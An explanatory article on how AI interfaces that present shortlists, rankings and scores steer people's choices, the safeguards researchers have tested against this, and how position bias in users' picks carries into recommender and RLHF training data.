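The limits improved accuracy because the model was better than most of the people using it. In a third study, people who chose limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose unlimited adjustments and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. Some of that difference could reflect who chose which method, but people randomly offered limited adjustments also did better than those offered unlimited ones. After a first round, people were about equally satisfied whether their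 adjustments were limited or unlimited.

Having had some control also made people more willing to give it up. When participants chose a method for their second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had had to use the model. The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen how much less accurate they were than the model, which may explain part of the gap.

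These experiments measured people's choices and satisfaction. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people care more about having some control over an outcome than about having a lot of it. This fits the data well, but they didn't ask people how much control they felt. The effect isn't specific to algorithms, since the chance to adjust another person's forecasts raised the share of people who used them from 21% to 41%.

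Understanding the model mattered less than being able to change its answers. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants how the model used each piece of information, such as temperature and time of day. Of these participants, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference that wasn't significant. Gubaydullina and colleagues let one group decide how heavily the model should weigh investor sentiment, but not change the forecasts afterwards. In that group, 58% chose the model, compared with 44% of participants who had no influence and 69% of those who could adjust the result.

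People sometimes improve a model's forecasts by adjusting them. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Most people, however, made the forecasts worse.

### Controls that do nothing

Some controls give people no influence. *The Illusion of Control*, published in 2018, describes an interview study and an online study of settings that were supposed to reorder a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often took responsibility for the mismatch.

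Hsu and colleagues tested the idea again with 762 adults from a random sample of the US population. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that showed a different random part of the feed at each position, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

This time the effect on satisfaction was tiny. The largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in the earlier work. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the older interface may have accidentally given people a real benefit. It showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider brought up new ones.

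Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. In the model, using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The estimated effect of using the working slider was slightly smaller, though the difference could easily be chance. People chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have been more inclined to feel in control anyway. Even so, a designer relying on this questionnaire couldn't have told which slider worked.

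In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people who had a slider but didn't use it also felt more in control than people without one, but they weren't more satisfied. But a minute of idle browsing is a weak test, and people looking for something specific might notice sooner that a setting does nothing.

People using real recommender systems often can't easily tell when they have less control than they feel they do. Someone who asks a feed for fewer posts of a certain kind has no record of what it would have shown otherwise. Hsu and colleagues point out that platforms seldom document what such settings do or give users an easy way to check.

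People's preferences can also be a poor guide to what gives them a sense of control. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tried several changes to the TikTok feed and found that small ones could strengthen people's sense of agency, the feeling of directing their own actions. People liked the version that divided the feed into pages best, but its measured effects were subtler. The researchers describe a tension between how well a change works and how intrusive people find it.

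### Picking, guiding and editing

People can do more with generated text than pick from it. Ding and colleagues compared four ways of writing news headlines in an experiment with GPT-3.5, which was among the best language models in 2022 but is far behind today's. Forty people with experience in journalism, editing or writing produced headlines for 20 articles, with ten people using each method. Another 20 people ranked these headlines alongside the published ones and ones the model had written alone.

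| Method | Average rank (1 is best, 6 is worst) | Time per headline | Felt control (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 3.8 | 112 seconds | 3.8 |
| Picking one of three generated headlines | 3.7 | 32 seconds | 3.4 |
| Choosing keywords, then picking | 3.4 | 42 seconds | 3.9 |
| Choosing keywords, picking, then editing | 3.4 | 98 seconds | 3.9 |
| The model alone | 3.2 | n/a | n/a |

Picking was fast, but it produced headlines that ranked about the same as handwritten ones. People who first told the model which keywords to emphasise got significantly better headlines and took only about ten seconds longer. Editing more than doubled the time without improving the ranking, and most edits were minor, such as replacing "the state's" with "New Mexico".

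Headlines from the model alone also ranked significantly better than the ones people picked from its suggestions. Human selection may have made the headlines slightly worse, although the comparison used only one headline per article from the model alone.

Felt control didn't differ significantly between the methods. But each group had only ten people, and each person tried only one method, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Ding and colleagues also doubt the question they used to measure felt control. Everyone could influence the headlines to some extent, so people could agree with the statement after very different amounts of influence. The researchers could have measured actual control by showing everyone the same three headlines and asking half the participants to write for a different readership.

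More recent studies of generative tools suggest that people care about having control before they make the final choice. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), writers who used AI tools mentioned editing most often as their way of controlling the writing. Some disliked large blocks of generated text because the blocks took away the chance to surprise themselves. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) asked users what a sense of agency meant to them. Six mentioned control over the process, four mentioned control over decisions, and three mentioned ownership. A grid of finished candidates gives users control over the decision but little control over the process.

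One participant defined agency as "how effectively I can communicate my intent to the AI" and how reliably it follows instructions. That comes close to actual control, but both studies relied on users' reports of their own experience, so neither can show whether the finished work would have been different if the person had wanted something else.

### Motivation or consent

An optimist can argue that feeling in control is valuable in itself. Faas and colleagues cite workplace research that links autonomy with motivation, well-being and job satisfaction. They also describe a study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main task had become entering data into an AI system and telling applicants its decisions. Some began manipulating the data to influence the decisions again. If people who lose control take it back in ways their employer can't see, giving them a limited official say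 may be safer than giving them none.

The forecasting experiments also support this view, since being able to make small adjustments persuaded people to use a model that forecast better than they did. The drone experiment supports it less, because the number of options had no significant effect on motivation. More motivated people took longer to decide, but only by about a tenth of a second for each point on the motivation scale.

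A pessimist can reply that feeling in control leads people to consent to outcomes the system determined. Someone who picked from a list has less reason to complain about it, and if the result is bad, the operator can point out that the user made the choice. People already tend not to notice steering, and users whose feed settings didn't work sometimes blamed themselves. Hsu and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which people with finer control over what personal information they shared then shared more of it.

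The law may add to the problem. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Faas and colleagues expect some overseers to do little more than approve what an AI recommends. These experiments don't show whether people accept blame for a harmful option they picked from an AI's list, so this part of the pessimist's case still rests mostly on argument.

I think both are right, but about different systems. Accepting the forecasting model was a good decision because the model was accurate and the researchers told people how large its errors were. Suppose an operator had secretly raised every forecast by ten percentiles for its own benefit. People allowed to adjust each forecast by two percentiles could have undone at most a fifth of the increase, and they might have accepted the model just as readily.

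## Which safeguards protect the person's judgment

People can feel in control of a choice that the system has largely made for them, so a designer who wants to protect their judgment has to change the interface and then measure what people pick. The designer can't drop the shortlist when the pool is too large to read. Most safeguards that researchers have tried address only one of the three ways an interface steers people (which options it includes, how it orders them and how it describes them), and nearly all take extra time or reduce accuracy or goodwill.

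### Judging before seeing the candidates

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have people record their own judgment before they see the system's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red flag wherever it was at least 60%. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the same information and could change their answers.

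When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The researchers also compared findings just above and just below the 60% threshold for flagging, where the AI's confidence is about the same and the main difference is the flag. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a diagnosis by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start and by 11 points among those who judged first. Those who judged first hardly ever changed an answer, so most of their 11 points probably came from real differences between the X-rays. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore a better estimate than the full 24 points of how much the flag steered radiologists who saw it from the start.

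Judging first reduced steering mainly because the radiologists rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI. This is a drawback when the AI is good, and this one was more accurate than they were. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, radiologists who judged first did better when the AI was wrong (66% correct, compared with 62%) but worse when it was right (94%, compared with 96%). These differences are small and uncertain, but if they are accurate, judging first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time.

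People revise more readily when the system responds to their reasoning. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 physicians who were given a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticised both. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they judged the case before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The AI alone scored 87%.

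The three-point difference between judging first and seeing the AI first could easily be chance. But physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, by 8.9%. Judging first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds, compared with 631), although the difference wasn't significant in the main analysis. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, judging first took no extra time.

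Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI anchored on the physician's answers. When the physician went first, the system received the physician's answers before producing its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did. A second opinion adds little if it repeats the first, so the obvious fix is for the system to produce its candidates before it receives the person's answer and show them afterwards.

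Recording people's first judgments can also help an employer measure steering, as it did for Rosbach and colleagues with pathologists. The employer could track how far people's answers shift toward the AI's, and how often a wrong suggestion leads someone to abandon a correct first answer. The second measure is the more useful warning sign because the first also counts sensible learning from good advice, but the second requires knowing the right answers.

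Asking people to form their own view before they see the system's options suits a diagnosis better than a long shortlist. A recruiter can't form a view of 400 applicants before seeing the 12 that the system chose, and someone who has already written a letter has less use for three AI drafts. Both could instead write down what they are looking for before they see the options. That seems sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether it reduces steering.

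### Making people stop and think

"Cognitive forcing function" is psychologists' term for an interruption that makes someone reason before deciding, such as a medical checklist. It doesn't change the options or their order, but is meant to weaken the influence of how the system presents them.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test with AI, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forcing designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

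| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also didn't raise overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it, judging from the figures. With forcing, they apparently rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones.

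People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its interface by user ratings may remove the protection. With the forcing designs, people who enjoy demanding mental work got significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%). Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

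More recently, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about an AI's plan. For each writing task, the system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

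Ghosh and colleagues found that asking about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the "what if" question didn't help and may have made things worse, yet participants thought it was the more helpful of the two. The study looked at plans one at a time, but the method would carry over easily to a system that proposes three. An interface could ask about each plan's assumptions before the person picks one.

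### Random order

Shuffling the list stops the system from always giving the most prominent position to the option it ranks highest. Rotating the options on a fixed schedule does the same, and puts each one first equally often. Competition regulators have more experience with this than AI designers do, because they have required "choice screens" on which people pick a web browser instead of keeping the one that came with the device.

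Early evidence on whether choice screens work was thin. European authorities made Microsoft offer a choice of browser in 2010, and *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (Vasquez Duque, 2026) says competition experts merely assumed for over ten years that it had worked. Authorities used choice screens again for Android phones in 2020 and in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and would gain from effective screens, says in *Beyond Choice Screens* that the earlier ones had very limited effect.

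In a Mozilla-funded experiment, Akesson, Luca and colleagues (*Can browser choice screens be effective?*, 2023) had 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated phone or computer. Most of them chose from a screen on which four leading browsers appeared in random order.

| Browser | Share when listed first | Fall when listed fourth | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 63% | 7.1 points | 11% |
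| Firefox | 23% | 3.8 points | 16% |
| Samsung Internet or Edge (the device's own browser) | 17% | 6.3 points | 38% |
| Opera | 5.2% | 1.3 points | 26% |

Random order removes the advantage a browser would get if the device always listed it first. About 17% of people would choose the device's own browser if it were always first, compared with about 13% when the order is random. But someone who sees Opera fourth is still less likely to pick it because of its position, so random order protects the browsers more than it protects the person choosing. The position effect was weaker when the browsers appeared side by side than in a vertical list, so layout can reduce it.

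Random order also can't undo influence that happens before the list appears. With random order in both cases, 19% of people chose the device's own browser when they had to click on it to reach the choice screen, compared with 11% when the screen appeared during set-up.

The harm from shuffling options depends on how well the system ranks them and how many of them people read. Suppose a system offers a writer four drafts, and it ranks the best one first 50% of the time, second 25%, third 15% and fourth 10%. A writer who reads only two drafts will see the best one 75% of the time in the system's order but 50% of the time in random order. A writer who reads all four will see it either way. Shuffling therefore does the most harm when people stop early, which is also when order influences them most.

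As a compromise, a designer could shuffle only the options that the system rates almost equally. A clearly better draft would stay on top, but tiny differences in score would no longer decide the order of near-ties. When that order is fixed, it can favour the same kind of applicant hundreds of times unnoticed.

### Hiding scores and ranks

Removing numbers and labels from the options stops those cues from anchoring the person's judgment. Facial recognition software, for example, often gives an investigator a shortlist of possible matches with a confidence score for each. In Stewart and Kukucka's (2025) *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a picture of a perpetrator with three candidates. Although the scores were assigned at random, participants rated whichever face had a high score as looking most like the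 perpetrator. Biographical details that suggested guilt had the same effect, so hiding the score wouldn't be enough if the screen also showed a criminal record.

In an older experiment, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers compared pairs of faces. Seeing a verdict didn't affect how well they told faces apart, but it changed how similar two faces had to look before they called them a match. Benk and Miller found the same kind of shift when people saw an AI's recommendation in a word task.

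Hiding only some of the information can backfire. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) compared people who saw a highly accurate system's similarity score with people who saw only its verdict of "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict leaned more toward "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. A score at least shows when the system's result is uncertain, so a designer who wants to remove the anchor should remove the verdict before the score.

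Hiding the system's scores and ranking withholds useful information. If a good diagnostic system gives one disease a 95% chance and two others a few per cent each, a doctor who sees the three names in random order may well choose worse than the system would alone. Hypothesis-driven support restores some of that information by showing the evidence without a recommendation. The interface could also reveal the scores after the doctor has made a first choice.

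### A way off the list

None of the safeguards so far helps much if the right candidate isn't on the list. Judging first can reveal the omission. A doctor who has already written down "malaria" will notice that it is missing, but still needs a way to choose it.

The simplest safeguard is a "none of these" button. In the large image study, the button lowered accuracy, apparently because people rejected good lists too often. The recruiters at Jobindex made better use of their freedom to search beyond the list.

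The outcome of skipping a choice also matters. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required browser choice screens on phones in the EU. Apple's version at first included a "Not Now" button, which left people with Apple's own browser, Safari. In iOS 18.2, released in December 2024, Apple removed the button and made people go through the full list before choosing. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in the EU with use elsewhere. In the tenth month after the rule took effect, Firefox use on Apple devices in the EU was about 59% higher than it would otherwise have been, and in the thirteenth month it was about 98% higher.

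Apple also showed the screen again to Safari users and gave newly downloaded browsers Safari's prominent place on the home screen, so the figures can't show how much the "Not Now" button mattered. They cover only Firefox, and two of the researchers work for Mozilla. Still, a button that looks like a way to refuse but returns people to the operator's preferred option is a poor safeguard.

From the fifteenth month onward, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple devices but only 12% higher on Android. Apple showed the choice screen to people who already owned a device, while Android showed it mainly on new devices. So offering alternatives does little if few people see them.

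Showing people the full pool creates a different problem, because long lists are hard to search accurately. In *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, reviewers who searched lists of 100 faces made more false identifications, found fewer true matches and took longer. Experience didn't prevent these problems. Accurate answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers who hadn't found a match after searching seemed to guess. A search box is probably better than a longer list, because someone who already has a candidate in mind can look for it without reading the rest.

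With generated text or images, people usually ask for new candidates instead. No experiment seems to isolate how this affects steering, but a simple calculation shows its limits. Suppose a writing assistant produces a formal letter one time in ten. Three drafts will include a formal one 27% of the time, and asking for three more drafts twice raises that to 61%. If the assistant never writes formally unless asked, requesting more drafts will never produce a formal letter. Letting people say what is missing ("make one formal") is a stronger safeguard, but it helps only people who know what they want.

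### Labels, warnings and explanations

Warnings have often failed to protect people's judgment, including in the experiments with sponsored books and biased writing suggestions. Explanations have often failed too, including those in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Taking the implicit association test didn't clearly make people follow the AI less.

A warning to distrust the system doesn't show people which candidate to pick instead, so facts about the candidates may be more useful. In the 2023 browser experiment, adding descriptions, star ratings and a page of questions and answers lowered the share of people choosing a Google, Samsung or Microsoft browser from 73% to 70%. The gains went mostly to Opera and Brave, which were highly rated. The effect was small, and only part of it was statistically clear. People took about 13 seconds longer to choose, roughly doubling the time they spent.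 This safeguard also depends on the facts coming from someone other than the party doing the steering. The browser ratings came from an app store, whereas the book chatbot wrote its own descriptions.

### Requiring people to supply the correction

Another idea is to have people correct the AI answers they reject, so that they engage with the mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people in the United States. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors.

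They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The rest only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone and contained four wrong figures and three correct ones.

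Requiring people to type the right figure made them reject fewer figures. They missed more errors, which fits the idea that people avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68%, compared with 66%), but this gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between participants. The paper's abstract stresses the missed errors and presents the requirement as harmful, although overall accuracy did not fall.

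Whether the benefit of fewer needless rejections outweighs the harm of more missed errors depends on how often the AI is right and how much damage each mistake does. Accuracy held steady even though most of the figures were wrong, so the rate of needless rejections must have fallen by more than the rate of missed errors rose. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was usually right, the requirement would make them more accurate. However, one of the three correct figures was so confusing that only 21% of people accepted it, and much of the drop in needless rejections may have come from that figure. A missed error can also do more damage than a needless rejection, for example when the figure is a drug dose.

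Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. People who had just seen three wrong answers in a row trusted the system about as much afterwards as people who had seen three right ones. This suggests that a few examples don't teach users how good a system is, though three may be too few. The bonus may have had little effect because people were already trying hard. It also couldn't teach them the reporting rules, and they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding those rules, compared with 82% of misspelt figures.

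People's attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 participants had taken a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who liked it accepted more wrong figures. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who hadn't taken the survey behaved much like those who favoured AI, which suggests that an ordinary pool of online workers tends to accept AI output too readily.

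Sceptics may not be better reviewers in general. They also rejected more correct figures, and a habit of rejecting figures helps when seven tables contain four errors. It might do more harm than good with an AI that makes one mistake in 50. The study also had no group working without suggestions, so it couldn't measure how much the AI steered anyone.

Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge whether answers are correct and others fix the rejected ones. For a shortlist, one person could reject all the candidates and a colleague could search for a better one. The first person would then have no reason to accept a poor candidate just to avoid the search, but the arrangement requires a second person, so it suits an organisation better than someone choosing a film.

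### Combining safeguards

Safeguards can work against each other. Hiding the scores makes a "none of these" button harder to use well, because a low score for every candidate is one of the best signs that the right answer is missing. A prompt to reflect makes people more willing to reject the system's suggestion, but having to type a replacement reduces that willingness. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, two prompts together did no better than one.

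If a doctor records a diagnosis first, the system can then show its full ranking with scores, because the doctor formed that diagnosis without seeing the ranking. Judging first can therefore replace random order, which hides the ranking. The doctor may still ignore the ranking, as the veterinary radiologists mostly did, so the system should point out where it differs from the doctor's diagnosis and explain why.

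How easy it should be to reject all the proposed options depends on how good the list is. If the list is reliable and there is a clear right answer, it is reasonable to ask people to name their alternative, since this may discourage them from rejecting the list because of a vague doubt. If the list is unreliable, or its operator earns a commission, the same requirement steers people toward the option the system recommends. For choices without a clear right answer, such as a letter or a film, there is little reason to make rejecting the list harder at all.

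### What published guidance asks for

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) lists 18 recommendations for designers, several of which concern the person's ability to refuse. A system should be easy to call up, dismiss and correct, and it should make clear how well it works and why it did what it did. The researchers had 49 designers check the guidelines against 20 products, which tested whether the advice was clear and applicable but not whether following it improves decisions.

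Later evidence supports some of these guidelines more than others. Beck and colleagues found that people correct less when correcting takes more work. But the image study shows that an easy exit can lower accuracy, and explanations have protected judgment only weakly. The guidelines don't mention asking people to judge before they see the AI's options, or randomising the order of those options. They were written as much for products such as email and navigation apps as for medical diagnosis, and most people wouldn't want to guess a route before seeing the app's suggestion.

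The EU's AI Act classes some systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on that output too much.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the high-risk rules will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

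The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is the weakest part of the article, if providers meet it with a warning or a training course. People who knew about a bias often followed it anyway. The power to override is more promising, but its value depends on the overseer's reasons for using it. The article does not require providers to measure how often overseers change a correct judgment to match a wrong output, although Rosbach and colleagues' method would make that possible.

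Article 14 contains one stronger safeguard. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. But two people who see the same high confidence score may make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestions. The second check would be more useful if at least one reviewer compared the faces before seeing the score.

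## What happens when people's picks become training data

Safeguards such as judging first and shuffling protect one choice at a time. Many systems also use people's picks to decide what to propose next, so a bias in one choice can carry over into later ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples of products that ask users to choose between outputs, and says the companies then train their models on those choices. It adds that researchers haven't thoroughly studied how subtle interface changes affect people's responses.

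Critics worry that training on people's picks makes steering permanent, because the system learns a preference that its own interface created. Defenders reply that picks are still the best evidence of what people want. Much of the dispute depends on whether a system can separate what people like from what the interface led them to pick.

### How a position effect becomes a preference

The loop has four steps:

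1. The system selects some candidates and puts them in order.
2. The person looks at some of them and picks one, or none.
3. The system records the pick as a preference for that candidate over the others.
4. Training makes the system favour candidates like the ones people picked, and the new version returns to step 1.

The error arises at step 3, because the record usually doesn't show which candidates the person looked at. Suppose a writing assistant shows 100 people two equally good drafts. Everyone looks at draft A, which comes first, but only half look at draft B. People who look at a draft pick it 40% of the time.

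| | Draft A (first) | Draft B (second) |
|---|---|---|
| People who looked at it | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded picks | 40 | 20 |
| Picks per person who looked | 40% | 40% |

A system trained on the recorded picks scores A higher and keeps it on top. The next 100 people split the same way, and after ten rounds A has 400 recorded picks and B has 200. The extra data increases the system's confidence but doesn't correct its error. If B had started on top, it would have the same lead over A.

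A better draft can get stuck in the same way. If 60% of the people who looked at B picked it, B would get 30 picks, still fewer than A's 40.

### Weighting each pick

The standard correction uses the fair-ranking model described earlier, in which a candidate's chance of being picked is the chance that the person looks at it, *p*, multiplied by the chance that they pick it once they have looked, *a*. Only *a* measures how much people like the candidate. If *N* people see the list, the expected number of picks is *N* × *p* × *a*. Counting each pick as 1/*p* picks gives:

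*N* × *p* × *a* × (1/*p*) = *N* × *a*

The chance of looking cancels out. This is called inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that the person looks.

In the example, each pick of A counts once and each pick of B counts twice, so A's 40 picks and B's 20 picks both give a score of 40. B's picks count twice because each person who picked B also stands in for another who would have picked it if they had looked at it. With the better version of B, the 30 picks count as 60, and B ranks first.

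Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, proved that the method gives the right answer on average for ranked lists, then tried it on a search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 places. They estimated how much attention each place got by comparing how often people clicked the same result in different places. The least-viewed places got about 12% as much attention as the first. A ranking trained on three weeks of clicks, weighted to correct for these differences, did significantly better with real users than the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

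In simulations, a system that ignored position hardly improved as it got more clicks. When picks were given more weight if people were less likely to look at the candidate, the system approached the quality of one trained on complete expert judgments. Weighting did worse when clicks were scarce, because a few picks can then carry very large weights. If people look at a candidate only 5% of the time, each pick counts as 20. Two picks total 40, but one more would make the total 60 and one fewer would make it 20. Designers can cap the weights, which reduces this noise but leaves some of the bias.

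### When the weighting fails

The method depends on knowing how often people look at each position. If A is always first and B always second, the record of 40 and 20 could mean that people look at B half as often or that they like it half as much. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, proved that for a widely used kind of ranking model, no amount of such data can show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, the system has to show some items in more than one position, or very similar items in different positions. Not every item has to move, because one item shown in positions 1 and 2 and another shown in positions 2 and 3 are enough to compare all three positions.

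Without such data, a designer has to assume the rates. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) gives a common formula, in which the chance of looking at a place is (1/rank)^η and η (eta) sets how steeply attention falls with rank. At η = 1, people look at the tenth place 10% of the time, so each pick there counts as 10. At η = 2, they look at it 1% of the time, so each pick counts as 100.

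Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. In the example, a designer who thinks 80% of people look at B gives it a score of 25, which is still closer to the truth than 20. One who thinks only 25% look gives it 80, which wrongly puts B far ahead. Joachims and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations.

Weighting also fails when people trust the ranking itself. Suppose everyone looks at both drafts, but ten people in every 100 pick whichever comes first because they assume it is better. A good draft gets 60 picks in first place and 50 in second, while a weak one gets 20 and 10. The good draft keeps 83% of its picks when it moves to second place and the weak one keeps only 50%, so no single weight fits both. The system would first have to subtract the ten extra picks. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes "affine" corrections, which can add or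 subtract as well as multiply.

Reweighting can't correct for a candidate that nobody sees, because there are no picks to reweight and the weight would be one divided by zero. Joachims and colleagues' proof therefore requires every relevant candidate to have some chance of being seen. Generative systems can easily break this condition. For example, if a writing assistant has stopped producing formal letters, its records contain no evidence that anyone wants one.

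### Learning from comparisons of answers

Developers train chatbots on picks through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, describe the usual method, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

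P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting it means adjusting the scores to make the recorded picks as likely as possible. If A wins three of every four comparisons with B, its score ends up about 1.1 above B's. The developer can then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, or have it write several and keep the highest-scoring one.

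A reward model trained on people's picks also learns the effects of how the options were presented. In the two-draft example, A got two-thirds of the picks, so the model would score A about 0.7 higher than the other draft, even though the drafts are equally good.

The formula also uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. A choice between two terrible answers can therefore leave the same record as a choice between two excellent ones. If both answers give the same wrong date, either pick rewards an answer with that date, and the reward model doesn't learn to score the mistake lower. The people choosing may have noticed the error every time but had no way to record it.

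An interface can collect some of the information that a pick leaves out. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared synthetic voices in Indian languages, let people answer "both good" or "both bad" instead of picking a voice. The interface locked this overall answer before asking about details, so that people couldn't change it to fit the reasons they gave later. The project also fitted Bradley–Terry scores, but these only show how the voices compare with each other, so a developer also needs the "both bad" answers to tell whether any voice is good enough.

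### Six ways to ask

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six interfaces for collecting opinions. They posted the paper in October 2026 but wrote it in 2022, so it used much older AI models. Each of the 360 participants used a system that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. The system proposed new versions after each round of feedback, for up to 20 rounds. Every interface had an "I don't know" option.

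| Interface | What it records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rate one candidate | How good it seems | People's standards drift, and they needed more rounds |
| Choose between two, ties allowed | Which is better | Doesn't show by how much |
| Rate several on separate sliders | How good each seems | People may not notice how the sliders compare |
| Rank several, no ties | A full order | Forces people to invent differences |
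| Rank several, ties allowed | An order with ties | Doesn't show the gaps between candidates |
| Rank several with distances, ties allowed | Order, ties and gaps | Slower per round than choosing between two |

Ou and colleagues recommend the last design, in which people place each candidate on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent". This lets people put all the candidates near the bottom, which they can't do by simply picking one. For quick decisions, the researchers recommend having people choose between two candidates.

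The evidence for ranking with distances is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Ou and colleagues write that it did best on both tasks, but their statistics clearly support this only for photos. For text, it scored no better than the other two kinds of ranking and significantly lower than choosing between two. These scores were also the system's estimates, calculated from people's feedback, of how much they liked its proposals. When asked directly, people weren't significantly more satisfied with ranking with distances than with choosing between two.

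### When the interface changes the answer

The way people are asked for their preferences can change which answer is recorded as better. Bansal and colleagues had people rate answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs. The ratings and the picks disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. In one case, people gave the more detailed answer a higher rating but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

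The 58% includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other didn't. Much of the rest may be ordinary inconsistency, because even with the same method, one person's pick matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time. But the method also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose a chatbot's best answers. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained version beat the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained version beat it by 5.3. When people rated answers instead, the comparison-trained version led by 4 points and the ratings-trained version by 5.

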